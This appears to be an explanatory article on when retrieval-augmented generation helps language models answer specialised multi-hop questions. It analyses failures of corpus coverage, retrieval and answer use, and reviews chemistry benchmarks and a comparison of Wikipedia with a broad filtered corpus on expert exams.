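# Retrieval augmentation on specialised multi-hop questions: when it helps language models and why general corpora often fail

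## How retrieval augmentation works and where it can fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with a search program to answer questions. The search program, or retriever, fetches passages from a body of text, the corpus, and the system adds them to the model's prompt before the model writes its answer. People use RAG to supply facts missing from a model's training data, such as recent news, a company's own documents or the literature of a narrow field.

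Retrieval augmentation helps with specialist questions that need several linked facts when the model lacks those facts and the corpus holds them in a form the retriever can find. General corpora, such as Wikipedia or a web crawl, are not assembled for one field and often fail the second condition, which is one reason Wikipedia adds little on expert exams.

### From question to prompt

Here is an invented chemistry question: "What is the boiling point of the solvent from which the Harlow group first crystallised compound K-17?" In this example, a single research paper reports that the group grew its crystals from anisole, and a reference work gives anisole's boiling point as 154 °C.

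The system splits its corpus into passages long before anyone asks this question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the article's title at the start of each. A split can separate the sentence that names K-17 from the sentence that names the solvent, so some systems let neighbouring passages overlap. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, used 220-word passages with a 50-word overlap for a chemistry corpus.

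The system then builds an index, for which there are two main designs. A sparse retriever matches words. The standard one, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus, so "K-17" helps it find the right passage more than "boiling" does. Word matching can miss paraphrases. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is answered by a passage about the "villain" Sauron.

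A dense retriever gets round this by comparing vectors, which are long lists of numbers. One neural network turns the question q into a vector E_Q(q), another turns each passage p into a vector E_P(p), and the score is their inner product:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q)ᵀ E_P(p)

The program scores a passage against a question by multiplying their vectors entry by entry (768 entries in this case) and adding up the results. Training raises the score of a question paired with a passage that answers it and lowers the score of other pairings. Since a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the system can compute all 21 million passage vectors in advance, then search for the highest scores when a question arrives.

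Neither dense retrieval nor BM25 is better on every question set. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the first 20 passages for 78.4% of questions with the dense retriever and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. They suspected this was partly because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words. Adding the two retrievers' scores together improved results on some sets but made them slightly worse on Natural Questions.

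Many systems then add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retriever's first results. The usual kind is a cross-encoder, which encodes the question and passage together instead of separately (*Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend*, 2022). Because it can't encode passages before the question arrives, it scores only a few dozen candidates. In *MultiHop-RAG*'s tests on news articles (Tang and Yang, 2024), reranking 20 candidates from one retriever raised the share of needed evidence found in the top four results from 46% to 66%.

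Finally, the system puts the top k passages, often five or ten, in the prompt with the question. A language model, called the answering model, reads them and writes the answer. Most prompts contain several distractors, which are supplied passages that do not help and may mislead the model.

### Hops and bridge entities

A hop is one link in a chain of facts, and a multi-hop question needs two or more. The K-17 question has two hops, from K-17 to anisole and from anisole to 154 °C. Anisole is the bridge entity, which links the hops, and the question does not name it.

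This is difficult for the retriever because the paper on K-17 shares several distinctive words with the question, while the entry on anisole shares only "boiling point", as do the entries on every other solvent. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) notes that some relevant passages have too little in common with a multi-hop question to be retrieved using the question alone. A second search for "anisole boiling point" would find the entry, but the system must first read the K-17 passage to know to search for anisole. Systems that search repeatedly use this approach.

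*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) measured how the missing name affects accuracy by testing one model on two kinds of two-hop question. Bridge questions leave out the linking entity, while comparison questions usually name both things ("Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?"). When the prompt held the two needed paragraphs among eight distractors, the model matched the reference answer exactly on 43.4% of bridge questions and 48.6% of comparison questions. When it had to rely on a search of the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, accuracy fell to 19.8% on bridge questions but only to 43.9% on comparison questions. The model is old and weak by present standards, but the contrast comes from the retrieval problem, not from the model reading the paragraphs.

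A question labelled multi-hop may need only one hop. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined a sample of HotpotQA's bridge questions and judged that only 27% required multi-hop reasoning. In another 35%, the distractors were so weak that a reader could find the answer in one paragraph, mostly by looking for the type of thing the question asked for. The number of hops also depends on the corpus. If a single paragraph of a data sheet gives K-17, its solvent and the solvent's boiling point, the question takes one hop when the corpus includes that data sheet.

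### Coverage, finding and use

A RAG system can fail in three ways. The corpus may not contain the needed fact, which is a failure of coverage (the share of needed facts that the corpus contains). The fact may be in the corpus but outside the top k results, which is a failure of finding. Or the model may answer wrongly even when the right passages reach the prompt, which is a failure of use. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) makes similar distinctions, listing missing content, documents that ranked too low, documents that were dropped before the prompt, and answers that the model failed to extract.

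Wikipedia probably doesn't cover everything needed to answer the K-17 question. It has an article on anisole, but it is unlikely to record which solvent one group used for one compound. A general corpus can thus contain the easier facts needed for a specialist multi-hop question but lack those that only specialists wrote down.

Coverage is also hard to check, because a corpus can contain the right document without the needed fact. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined 6,401 hops of MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions that marks the supporting paragraph for each hop. The marked paragraph was absent from the retrieved passages in 30.7% of hops. In another 27.3% it was present, but a language model judge could not find the needed fact in the retrieved passages. They call these extraction failures, but when they searched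 the rest of the corpus, they found no passage that stated the fact in 97.7% of these cases, which makes those cases gaps in coverage. The 27.3% figure is probably too high. When they matched passages strictly hop by hop, they counted only 598 extraction failures, about 9% of hops, and where the judge disagreed with human annotators, it was usually stricter than they were.

A system can fail to find a passage because no query would have retrieved it or because the system never searched for it. These failures look the same from outside, but Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. In their example, a system is asked who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. It may wrongly identify the publisher as William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, even though passages about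 the real publisher, Frederick Douglass, are in the corpus and easy to retrieve.

To see how often this happens, Wei and colleagues kept the retriever and corpus fixed and gave the model a running checklist of sub-questions still open. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the number of wrong answers that lacked a required passage fell from 382 to 234. Any passage that the checklist recovered must have been reachable all along. The total number of wrong answers hardly moved, though, from 551 to 533. The model now more often answered before its evidence was sufficient, or gave up. (Part of that shift is bookkeeping, since the checklist makes premature answers visible that would otherwise count as missing passages.)

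Models can also fail to use retrieved text in a large share of cases. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) studied systems that organise the corpus as a network of entities. It reports that the answer was somewhere in the prompt for 77.2% of MuSiQue questions, but a model with 8 billion parameters got only 23.6% right. The first figure is a generous measure of retrieval, since the text that links the answer to the question may be missing. The paper also used a stricter test, which required every linking entity to be in the prompt, and still attributed most errors to reasoning in five of six pairings of model and question set.

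The share of errors caused by retrieval rather than by the answering model varies considerably between systems. In the baseline that Wei and colleagues tested, 66–69% of wrong answers lacked a required passage. In *PRISM* (2025), which also used MuSiQue, about 53% of mismatched answers came after the system had retrieved everything needed. These results need not conflict, because the answering model causes a larger share of the remaining errors when retrieval is better, and *PRISM* counted any departure from the reference wording as a mismatch. But a breakdown measured on one system can't be assumed to hold for another, let alone for chemistry questions when it was measured on Wikipedia ones.

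### A simple model of the chain

A rough formula shows how these failures combine. Let c be the coverage, r the chance that the system finds a fact that is in the corpus, and u the chance that the model uses the complete set of facts correctly. A question with H hops then succeeds with probability

P = (c · r)^H · u

The corpus must contain each fact and the retriever must find it, so the probability of success includes a factor of c · r for every hop. It includes u only once because the model combines the facts once. With c = 0.9, r = 0.7 and u = 0.85, a one-hop question succeeds about 54% of the time and a three-hop question about 21%. The table compares this case with two that have a perfect retriever.

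| Hops | c = 0.9, r = 0.7 | c = 0.9, r = 1 | c = 0.5, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 77% | 43% |
| 2 | 34% | 69% | 21% |
| 3 | 21% | 62% | 11% |
| 4 | 13% | 56% | 5% |

The last column is the relevant one for general corpora. If a corpus holds half of the facts that a field's questions need, no retriever can raise the result for three-hop questions above 11%, even though that coverage is respectable for single facts.

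The formula is crude, and its omissions can make its estimate too high or too low. It treats gaps in the corpus as independent, but in practice they cluster by topic. If a corpus with c = 0.9 held all the facts for nine questions in ten and none for the tenth, the three-hop figure would rise from 21% to 26%.

The chances of finding each fact are not independent either, because a system that misses anisole does not know what to look up next. So r is best read as the chance of finding a fact once the earlier links are in place. Mo and colleagues found that the needed fact was present for 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second, 30.7% of third and 18.5% of fourth. If hops were independent and equally difficult, the percentage would be the same at each one. A chain in which every link holds with probability 0.685 would give 69%, 47%, 32% and 22%, which is close to the measured figures. The comparison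 is loose, since only the longer questions have a third or fourth hop.

The quantities r and u also can't be adjusted independently, because raising k brings in more distractors along with more of the needed passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieval kept improving as k increased, but answer quality peaked at a moderate k and then declined.

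The biggest omission is what the model already knows. Suppose that it knows each needed fact with probability 0.5, independently of what the system retrieves. Then a hop fails only if both memory and retrieval fail, and the three-hop figure climbs from 21% to about 46%. Without any retrieval it would be about 11%. That is a handsome gain, but independence is a kind assumption. A model is most likely to know the facts that many public texts repeat, and those are also the facts that a general corpus is most likely to hold. In the extreme case where the corpus covers only what the model knows already, retrieval adds nothing however good the retriever is. (On multiple-choice exams, lucky guesses raise every score as well.)

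### Locating a failure with three scores

Researchers can partly separate these causes by running the same questions under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model answers from its weights alone. In the retrieval condition, it gets the passages the system fetched. In the oracle condition, it gets passages that researchers chose because they contain the answer or the needed facts.

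A high closed-book score means there was little for retrieval to add. If the closed-book score is low and the oracle score is high, the model lacked the facts but can use them when it has them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *DomainRAG*, where GPT-3.5 scored 19% closed-book and 92% with the right references on 90 short questions about admission to a Chinese university. If the oracle score is low, the model struggles to use the facts even when it has them, and a better corpus or retriever will not fix that. A retrieval score below the closed-book score suggests that distractors are making the model's answers worse.

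The gap between the retrieval score and the oracle score shows how much accuracy is lost because the corpus lacks the right passages or the retriever misses them. Tang and Yang found that GPT-4 answered 56% of their questions correctly with retrieved passages and 89% with the right ones, a gap of 33 percentage points. Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open model, rose only from 32% to 36%. Both models used the same retriever, so improving it would have helped GPT-4 a lot but Mixtral very little. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the retrieval run included 301 questions, out of 2,556, for which the correct response was that the corpus held no answer, and the oracle run left these out.

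The three scores cannot be used to separate the corpus's coverage of the needed facts from the retriever's ability to find them. In the worked example, a model with no knowledge of its own would score 85% on three-hop questions under the oracle condition and 21% with retrieval. Dividing 21% by 85% and taking the cube root gives c · r = 0.63, but that value could come from a good corpus with a mediocre retriever or a mediocre corpus with a good retriever. Telling these apart requires checking whether the corpus contains the facts. Many studies skip this step, so when they report that retrieval did not help, the cause may be the retriever, the corpus or both.

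The oracle score is not a strict ceiling either, because it measures how well a model uses all the right passages under one prompt, and a different way of working through the evidence can produce a higher score. Across eleven models, Astaraki and colleagues recorded average scores of 37.2% closed-book, 69.1% with all the right passages supplied at once, and 80.9% when the models searched step by step for themselves.

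### Tests written from Wikipedia

RAG got its name and its first full demonstration in 2020, when Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a dense retriever to a text-generating model. One of their two versions computed the probability of an answer y to a question x as a weighted sum over the top k passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

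Each term conditions the whole answer on a single passage, so no term would contain both the K-17 paper and the entry on anisole. The other version could draw on a different passage for each word or word fragment of the answer. Later systems mostly put all k passages in one prompt, so the model can at least process them together.

Every experiment used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia as its corpus, and many of the questions came from Wikipedia too. For Natural Questions, annotators had marked the answers inside Wikipedia articles. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, many of them joined by a hyperlink, and asked for questions that needed both. Because these questions were built from Wikipedia, the corpus covered nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues also steered HotpotQA, the best-known multi-hop test, away from specialist material by restricting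 the bridge entities to hand-picked pages, because workers found it hard to write sensible questions about highly technical subjects such as the IPv4 internet protocol.

Wikipedia was not a perfect match for the test questions. TriviaQA took its questions from trivia on the web, and Lewis and colleagues noted that Wikipedia alone could not answer some of the questions in MS MARCO, which they also tested. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, so some of its score came from the model's own weights. Wang and colleagues later argued that, because most language models train on Wikipedia, a good score with Wikipedia passages may come more from the model's memory than from the passages.

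Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *RAG in the Wild* that high accuracy on such benchmarks is not very surprising, given how well the corpus covers the questions. The early results show that retrieval works when c is near 1, but they don't provide an estimate of c for a chemist's or physician's questions to the same corpus. With three hops, the result depends on c³.

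## Chemistry questions answered from memory and with the right passages

Khodadad, Kasmaee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a multi-hop test mainly from chemistry preprints instead of Wikipedia. The team, from McMaster University and the chemical company BASF, put 971 questions to 13 model configurations, first closed-book and then in the oracle condition. Scores averaged 39% from memory and 75% with the right passages. The team ran no retriever, so a real search might achieve only part of this gain of 36 percentage points.

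### Building questions from preprints

Khodadad and colleagues started with papers from ChemRxiv, where chemists post their work before peer review. They took up to 500 words from the start of each paper's introduction and cut them into chunks of at most 128 words. A named-entity recogniser, a program that picks out names of a given kind, marked the chemicals. GPT-4o then discarded false hits and extracted the relations between the rest. This produced a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are mostly chemicals and whose links are relations such as "dissolves in". The team added node descriptions from Wikipedia and PubChem, a public database of compounds.

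A program then sampled paths of one to four links through the graph, taking each link from a different source text. A language model wrote a one-hop question for each link, and OpenAI's o3-mini merged these into one question with a short answer.

One such path runs from carbon dioxide to carbonylation reactions, with formic acid as the bridge entity. One source describes carbon dioxide as a renewable raw material for formic acid, and the other describes formic acid as a safer substitute for toxic carbon monoxide in carbonylation, which produces carboxylic acids. The question is which process uses the simplest carboxylic acid, made from carbon dioxide, as a non-gaseous surrogate to make carboxylic acids safely.

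This example doesn't need both hops. The passage on carbonylation mentions the non-gaseous surrogate, the safety problem and the carboxylic acids, so a reader can match it to the question without working out what comes from carbon dioxide. Khodadad, Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) later published an enlarged version under the same title, and its four-hop example has a similar shortcut. The chain runs from solution to graphene, membranes, nitrogen and finally a porous chromium compound that takes up oxygen much more readily than nitrogen. But the question also includes a description of nitrogen as the major diatomic gas of the atmosphere, so a reader can skip the first three links. The last link is much harder, since few texts outside the specialist literature are likely to name that compound.

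The benchmark draws on paper introductions, which mostly cover what a field already knows. A detail such as the solvent used to crystallise one compound would appear in the experimental section. So models probably know less about chemists' new results than their closed-book scores on this benchmark suggest.

### Scores with and without the passages

The table gives a selection of scores from both versions of the benchmark, in per cent.

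| Model | Closed-book, 2025 | Oracle, 2025 | Closed-book, 2026 | Oracle, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 47.6 | 80.3 | 39.4 | 69.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 45.7 | 84.4 | 39.8 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.8 | 80.0 | 37.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.4 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | 68.8 | 32.3 | 56.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 35.7 | 79.8 | 31.1 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.1 | 65.2 | 25.1 | 53.5 |
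| GPT-5 | – | – | 45.1 | 71.7 |

In the 2025 version, the passages raised every configuration's score by 29 to 45 points. By the three-score test, this is the favourable case for retrieval.

A model that knows more chemistry doesn't necessarily use passages better. GPT-4o beat QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, by 4.5 points from memory but trailed it by 11 points with the passages. (Reasoning models write out long working before they answer.)

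Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers a cleaner comparison because it can run with or without this working, which Anthropic calls thinking. Thinking raised its closed-book score by only 0.9 points, or about nine questions, and its oracle score by 4.3. This suggests that thinking helps a model combine facts but can't supply missing ones. Claude wrote an average of 1,777 tokens (words or word fragments) without passages, where thinking helped less, and 715 with them.

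### Chemistry questions built from Wikipedia

Khodadad and colleagues ran the same models on about 980 HotpotQA questions whose articles fall within Wikipedia's chemistry category. The models averaged 49% closed-book and 78% with the supporting paragraphs, compared with 39% and 75% on the new benchmark. They suggest that the closed-book score may be higher because the models' training data included Wikipedia, whereas the preprints are more recent.

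The oracle scores look similar only because one run failed. Mistral Large scored 0.9% on the HotpotQA questions with the supporting paragraphs in its prompt, after scoring 73.9% on the new benchmark. A formatting or grading fault is much more likely than an inability to read the paragraphs. Without Mistral, the HotpotQA averages rise to 53% from memory and 84% with the passages, while those on the new benchmark stay at 39% and 75%. Scores on the preprint questions were therefore 13 points lower from memory and 10 points lower with the passages. In the 2026 version, the same calculation gives a gap of about 20 points in both conditions.

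This weakens the argument based on averages. If the preprint questions remain harder when the model has the passages, much of the closed-book gap may be due to how hard the questions are. HotpotQA also includes comparison questions, which guessing can often get right half the time.

The effect of thinking is better evidence that the models had absorbed Wikipedia. On the HotpotQA questions, thinking raised Claude's closed-book score by 7.0 points and its oracle score by 0.9, the reverse of the pattern on the preprint questions. A plausible explanation is that Claude had already learned many of the Wikipedia facts and thinking helped it connect them. With the paragraphs supplied, the questions were easy enough that thinking added little.

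A Wikipedia corpus would therefore often give these models facts they already have. Retrieval can add more on the preprint questions if the corpus contains the preprints.

### Longer chains

The 2025 paper is inconsistent about how the number of hops affects closed-book scores. According to the main text, one-hop questions are easier than multi-hop ones when the model has the passages, but not when it answers from memory. In the appendix, however, closed-book accuracy declines as hops increase. The 2026 version resolves this, at least for the enlarged set, by reporting every model's score at each hop count. The table averages these scores over its 14 configurations. The last column shows the closed-book scores expected if a model had to recall every link separately and knew each with the probability measured on one-hop questions.

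| Hops | Oracle | Closed-book | Closed-book if each link needed separate recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 64% | 33% | 15% |
| 3 | 64% | 33% | 6% |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 2% |

Closed-book accuracy declines with more hops, but far more slowly than in the last column. Models that get only 39% of one-hop questions right could hardly answer 30% of four-hop questions if each required recalling four obscure facts. Either the extra links are mostly common knowledge or the questions contain shortcuts like the one to nitrogen. The number of hops in this benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many specialist facts a question needs. If every link were as obscure as the chromium compound, closed-book scores on long chains would probably be much lower, and retrieval would have more room to improve them.

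### Problems with the questions and grading

To reduce ambiguity, Khodadad and colleagues removed every question that all the models got wrong. This also removes sound questions that were too hard for the models, and it raises every score. The 2026 version gives an idea of how much. It has 1,188 questions, 217 more than before, and the original 13 configurations average 33% closed-book and 65% with passages. If the models had kept their scores on the original questions and missed every added one, the averages would have been 32% and 61%. The added questions are therefore probably ones that most models miss. The change of grader from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini may also explain some of the fall in scores.

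Using o3-mini to write the questions may have favoured it. It had the best closed-book score in 2025, and the team acknowledged a possible slight bias. In the 2026 version, GPT-5 scored best and o3-mini scored about the same as DeepSeek R1 and Claude with thinking, so any advantage was small or depended on the question set and grader.

The GPT-5 oracle score is hard to compare with the others because GPT-5 seems to have received much less text. Its prompts with passages averaged 689 tokens, compared with 1,617 for GPT-4o, although the two models' closed-book prompts were almost equal in length. The difference could have helped or hurt GPT-5.

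Grading against a single expected answer can also penalise a model that has understood the passages correctly. Chemists reviewed 120 questions for the 2026 version and rated 12 of them poor, mostly because more than one answer was valid. Some errors, though, were real failures to use the passages correctly. In a sample of 50 medium and hard questions, Khodadad and colleagues found that 61% of wrong answers came from models picking the wrong thing from the supplied text. The other 39% did not occur in the text and apparently came from the models' memory.

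### Writing out the steps, and searching for the passages

The oracle prompt also lowered scores by asking for only the answer. GPT-4o's replies averaged ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Astaraki and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Khodadad's, gave three model configurations the same passages and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4o rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking from 68.1% to 81.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking from 73.3% to 83.2%.

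Roughly four-fifths of the apparent advantage of repeated search over ideal evidence came from letting the models write out their reasoning. With search, the three configurations scored 82.0%, 84.5% and 86.1%, only about three or four points above their step-by-step scores. Astaraki and colleagues argue, fairly, that staged search still matters because it scored higher in all three cases, once with less output, but the remaining effect is small.

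The search was also easier than a chemist's would be, because it ran over the benchmark's own documents, where coverage is nearly complete. Even there, the system found nothing on at least one needed hop in 16% of runs. Among questions a model had missed closed-book, accuracy averaged 77.9% when the search found something on every hop and 49.2% when it didn't. These comparisons overstate the damage from a missed hop if harder questions tend to have the hops that are hardest to find.

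More often, in 58.6% of wrong answers, the system had found material on every hop but the model failed to put it together. One cause was confusion between similar chemicals. When a related but wrong family of compounds dominated the results, accuracy was 30.9%, compared with 84.8% otherwise. A language model assigned these labels from the search logs, so they are approximate. With search, the models also got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory.

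The newest models in these tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Frontier models of 2026 make very few errors with supplied documents, so they would probably get fewer questions wrong when given the right passages.

### Real retrieval over several chemistry corpora

In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested which outside corpora would help a chemist, which a search over the benchmark's own documents can't show. They used six corpora, eight models and 1,932 questions from four sets: college exam questions (MMLU-Chem), textbook calculations (SciBench), multiple-choice problems on molecules and reactions (ChemBench4K), and open-ended versions of similar problems (Mol-Instructions). None of these sets was designed as a multi-hop test, so the results bear on whether a corpus contains the needed passages and whether a search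 finds them, rather than on how errors build up over several steps.

Retrieval from all six corpora together raised the average score by about five points, from 30% to 35%, an average relative gain of 17.4%. Almost three-quarters of that rise came from Mol-Instructions. The strongest models gained nothing on the college exam questions, with GPT-4o going from 74.6% to 73.9% and OpenAI's o1 from 85.8% to 85.5%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned the material in training.

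They then compared the corpora one at a time, with GPT-3.5-turbo answering the questions. The table shows results when the system merged the rankings of four retrievers and gave the model the top five passages. The average includes SciBench.

| Corpus | Passages | MMLU-Chem | ChemBench4K | Mol-Instructions | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.2 | 30.5 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| Wikipedia | 29.9 million | 50.2 | 38.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |
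| PubMed abstracts | 23.9 million | 48.2 | 37.1 | 25.7 | 30.0 |
| PubChem | 14.6 million | 48.8 | 37.4 | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| Research papers | 32.7 million | 44.6 | 39.1 | 31.8 | 31.1 |
| Textbooks | 5,521 | 52.5 | 37.3 | 29.4 | 32.7 |
| US patents | 143,000 | 49.2 | 43.4 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| All six | 101 million | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 38.0 |

Retrieving from Wikipedia added two points on average, nearly all of them from ChemBench4K. Every corpus added at least six points on that benchmark, including PubMed, which is mostly about biomedicine. Since the gain hardly depended on what the passages contained, it probably didn't come from chemical facts. The extra text may have changed how GPT-3.5 chose or formatted its answers.

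A specialist corpus was not enough either. PubMed, PubChem and the research papers all did slightly worse than Wikipedia on average, while a few thousand passages from textbooks did slightly better. A corpus seems to help when it contains the kind of fact needed to answer the question. Textbooks suited exam questions, and patents, which record reactions, suited questions about reactions.

On Mol-Instructions, searching the patents with BM25, which matches exact words and symbols, scored 56.2%, while the three dense retrievers scored between 32% and 38%. This large gap suggests that some patents may contain the tested reactions or close copies of them. Looking up a recorded reaction is a legitimate use of retrieval, but success at it is weak evidence that retrieval helps with unrecorded reactions.

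Comparing patents with the full collection separates two problems that the three scores can't: passages missing from the collection and passages the retrievers fail to find. The full collection includes all the patents, so its coverage can't be lower, yet the Mol-Instructions score fell from 56.7% to 45.8% when the system searched everything. The retrievers had to pick out the useful passages from among a hundred million others, and they ranked many of them too low. In a multi-hop question this could happen at every step, so adding corpora can lower scores even when each one contains some of the needed facts.

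Later results also suggest that search was a large part of the problem. *UniK* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B scored 58.6% on ChemBench4K and 64.5% on Mol-Instructions with its retrieval system, compared with 26.3% and 49.7% with Zhong and colleagues' retrieval. These figures come from the system's own developers, and the gains reflect better search only if both systems searched the same text.

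Chemistry is especially hard for retrievers because one compound can have many names. Anisole is also called methoxybenzene, and in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, it is COc1ccccc1. A question may use the SMILES string while the relevant paper uses a name, so BM25 can't match them. *MolE-RAG* (2026), which searches the same six-source collection, adds the compound's synonyms and the task's technical terms to the query to address this.

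Better queries can't recover papers that a corpus leaves out. Khodadad and colleagues could use only preprints whose licences allowed redistribution, and any shared collection faces similar limits. *Lit2Vec* (2026) describes how to assemble a legally screened chemistry corpus for search, and notes that even large collections such as ChemPile suit model training better than retrieval.

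## Wikipedia against a broad, filtered corpus on expert exams

In Zhong and colleagues' chemistry tests, Wikipedia added about two points to GPT-3.5's average, and most specialist corpora did no better. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a broad corpus chosen with more care adds more. Its corpus, CompactDS, holds 380 billion words of filtered web text, textbooks, mathematics, research papers and forum posts. The open model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.3% on five exam benchmarks without retrieval, 49.0% with the standard Wikipedia corpus and 55.1% with CompactDS.

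About half of the gap between Wikipedia and CompactDS comes from the difference in their text. The rest comes from giving the model more passages and ranking them with a better encoder, which the team did not try with Wikipedia alone.

### Building and searching CompactDS

The closest earlier corpus was MassiveDS, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens that Shao, He and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. General web pages make up 83% of it, and searching it quickly takes over 12 terabytes of memory. Lyu and colleagues suspected that most of the web text was useless for retrieval. They kept all of one small, cleaned set of web pages, but only those pages from a larger set that a classifier rated highly for educational value. This cut the web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion.

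They then added material that web crawls often miss, especially educational text extracted from PDFs. The other sources are mathematical web pages and proofs, research papers, PubMed, books, code, Reddit, Stack Exchange, and two copies of Wikipedia. The smaller copy, Karpukhin and colleagues' 2018 set, has become the usual corpus in RAG research and accounts for 0.6% of the words in CompactDS.

The corpus contains 1.85 billion passages of up to 256 words. A small encoder called Contriever turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. Storing these vectors at full precision would take 5.4 terabytes, so the team compressed them. The index groups similar vectors into clusters, cuts each vector into short pieces, and replaces each piece with the number of the nearest entry in a small codebook. The compressed index takes up 456 gigabytes, or about 250 bytes per passage, and fits in the memory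 of one large server.

Compressed vectors give only approximate scores, so the system uses them to pick up to 1,000 candidates. GritLM, an encoder with 7 billion parameters, then scores the candidates exactly, using uncompressed vectors stored on disk. This reranks them faster than a cross-encoder would. The top 3 or 10 go into the prompt.

The exams were MMLU (57 subjects from college mathematics to law), MMLU Pro (a harder version with ten options per question), AGI Eval (questions from tests such as the SAT and LSAT), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which experts wrote to resist web search). None of these exams labels the hops in its questions, though many questions need several facts or steps. The system searched once per question, using the question itself as the query, so it could not look up a bridge entity it had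 just found.

### One corpus at a time

The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's percentage scores when it received three passages from a single source. These runs used only the first search stage. The average also includes MMLU and GPQA.

| Corpus | MMLU Pro | AGI Eval | MATH | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 56.2 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 58.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Educational text | 47.4 | 56.0 | 45.9 | 51.3 |
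| Filtered web pages | 45.1 | 56.8 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| Books | 44.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| Research papers (peS2o) | 42.3 | 55.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Wikipedia, 2023 copy | 43.0 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Wikipedia, standard 2018 set | 41.9 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| Reddit | 41.4 | 56.5 | 45.9 | 49.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 41.0 | 57.0 | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| GitHub code | 40.4 | 57.0 | 44.7 | 48.4 |
| PubMed | 40.7 | 56.1 | 44.9 | 48.4 |
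| arXiv papers | 39.5 | 57.5 | 45.7 | 48.0 |
| All sources together | 47.7 | 58.9 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

The standard Wikipedia set added 0.7 points. This gain could be chance, because the sampling error of each average is about the same size, based on a rough calculation from the number of questions. On MMLU, which has by far the most questions, Wikipedia added about two points, which is probably a real improvement.

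Shao and colleagues had found much the same with an older model, Llama 2 7B, and their results help explain it. The standard Wikipedia set raised that model's score by 8.0 points on Natural Questions and 8.5 on TriviaQA, but by only 2.5 on MMLU and 1.9 on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The retriever and the model were the same each time, so both could make good use of Wikipedia when it suited the questions. Searching all of MassiveDS instead, a far larger corpus made up mostly of unfiltered web pages, added only about one more point on each exam.

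Size was also a poor predictor of how much each source in CompactDS helped. The mathematics set, with 7.8 billion words, scored higher than the filtered web pages, with 172 billion. (Its score of 51.6 may be slightly too high, because it matches the score Lyu and colleagues report elsewhere for a run with exact search. Compressed search gave 50.7.) How well the source matched the exam mattered more, as it had in chemistry. Educational text raised MMLU Pro scores by 7.6 points but did not improve MATH scores, while the mathematics set raised MATH scores by 5.8 points.

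### How much diversity adds

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a diverse corpus is critical and that no single source is enough. But their headline score of 55.1 also reflects changes to the search, so comparing it with the single-source scores overstates the value of diversity. The next table separates these changes.

| Corpus | Passages | Second encoder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, standard set | 3 | no | 49.0 |
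| Educational text | 3 | no | 51.3 |
| All sources | 3 | no | 52.2 |
| All sources | 10 | no | 53.8 |
| All sources | 3 | yes | 54.1 |
| All sources | 10 | yes | 55.1 |

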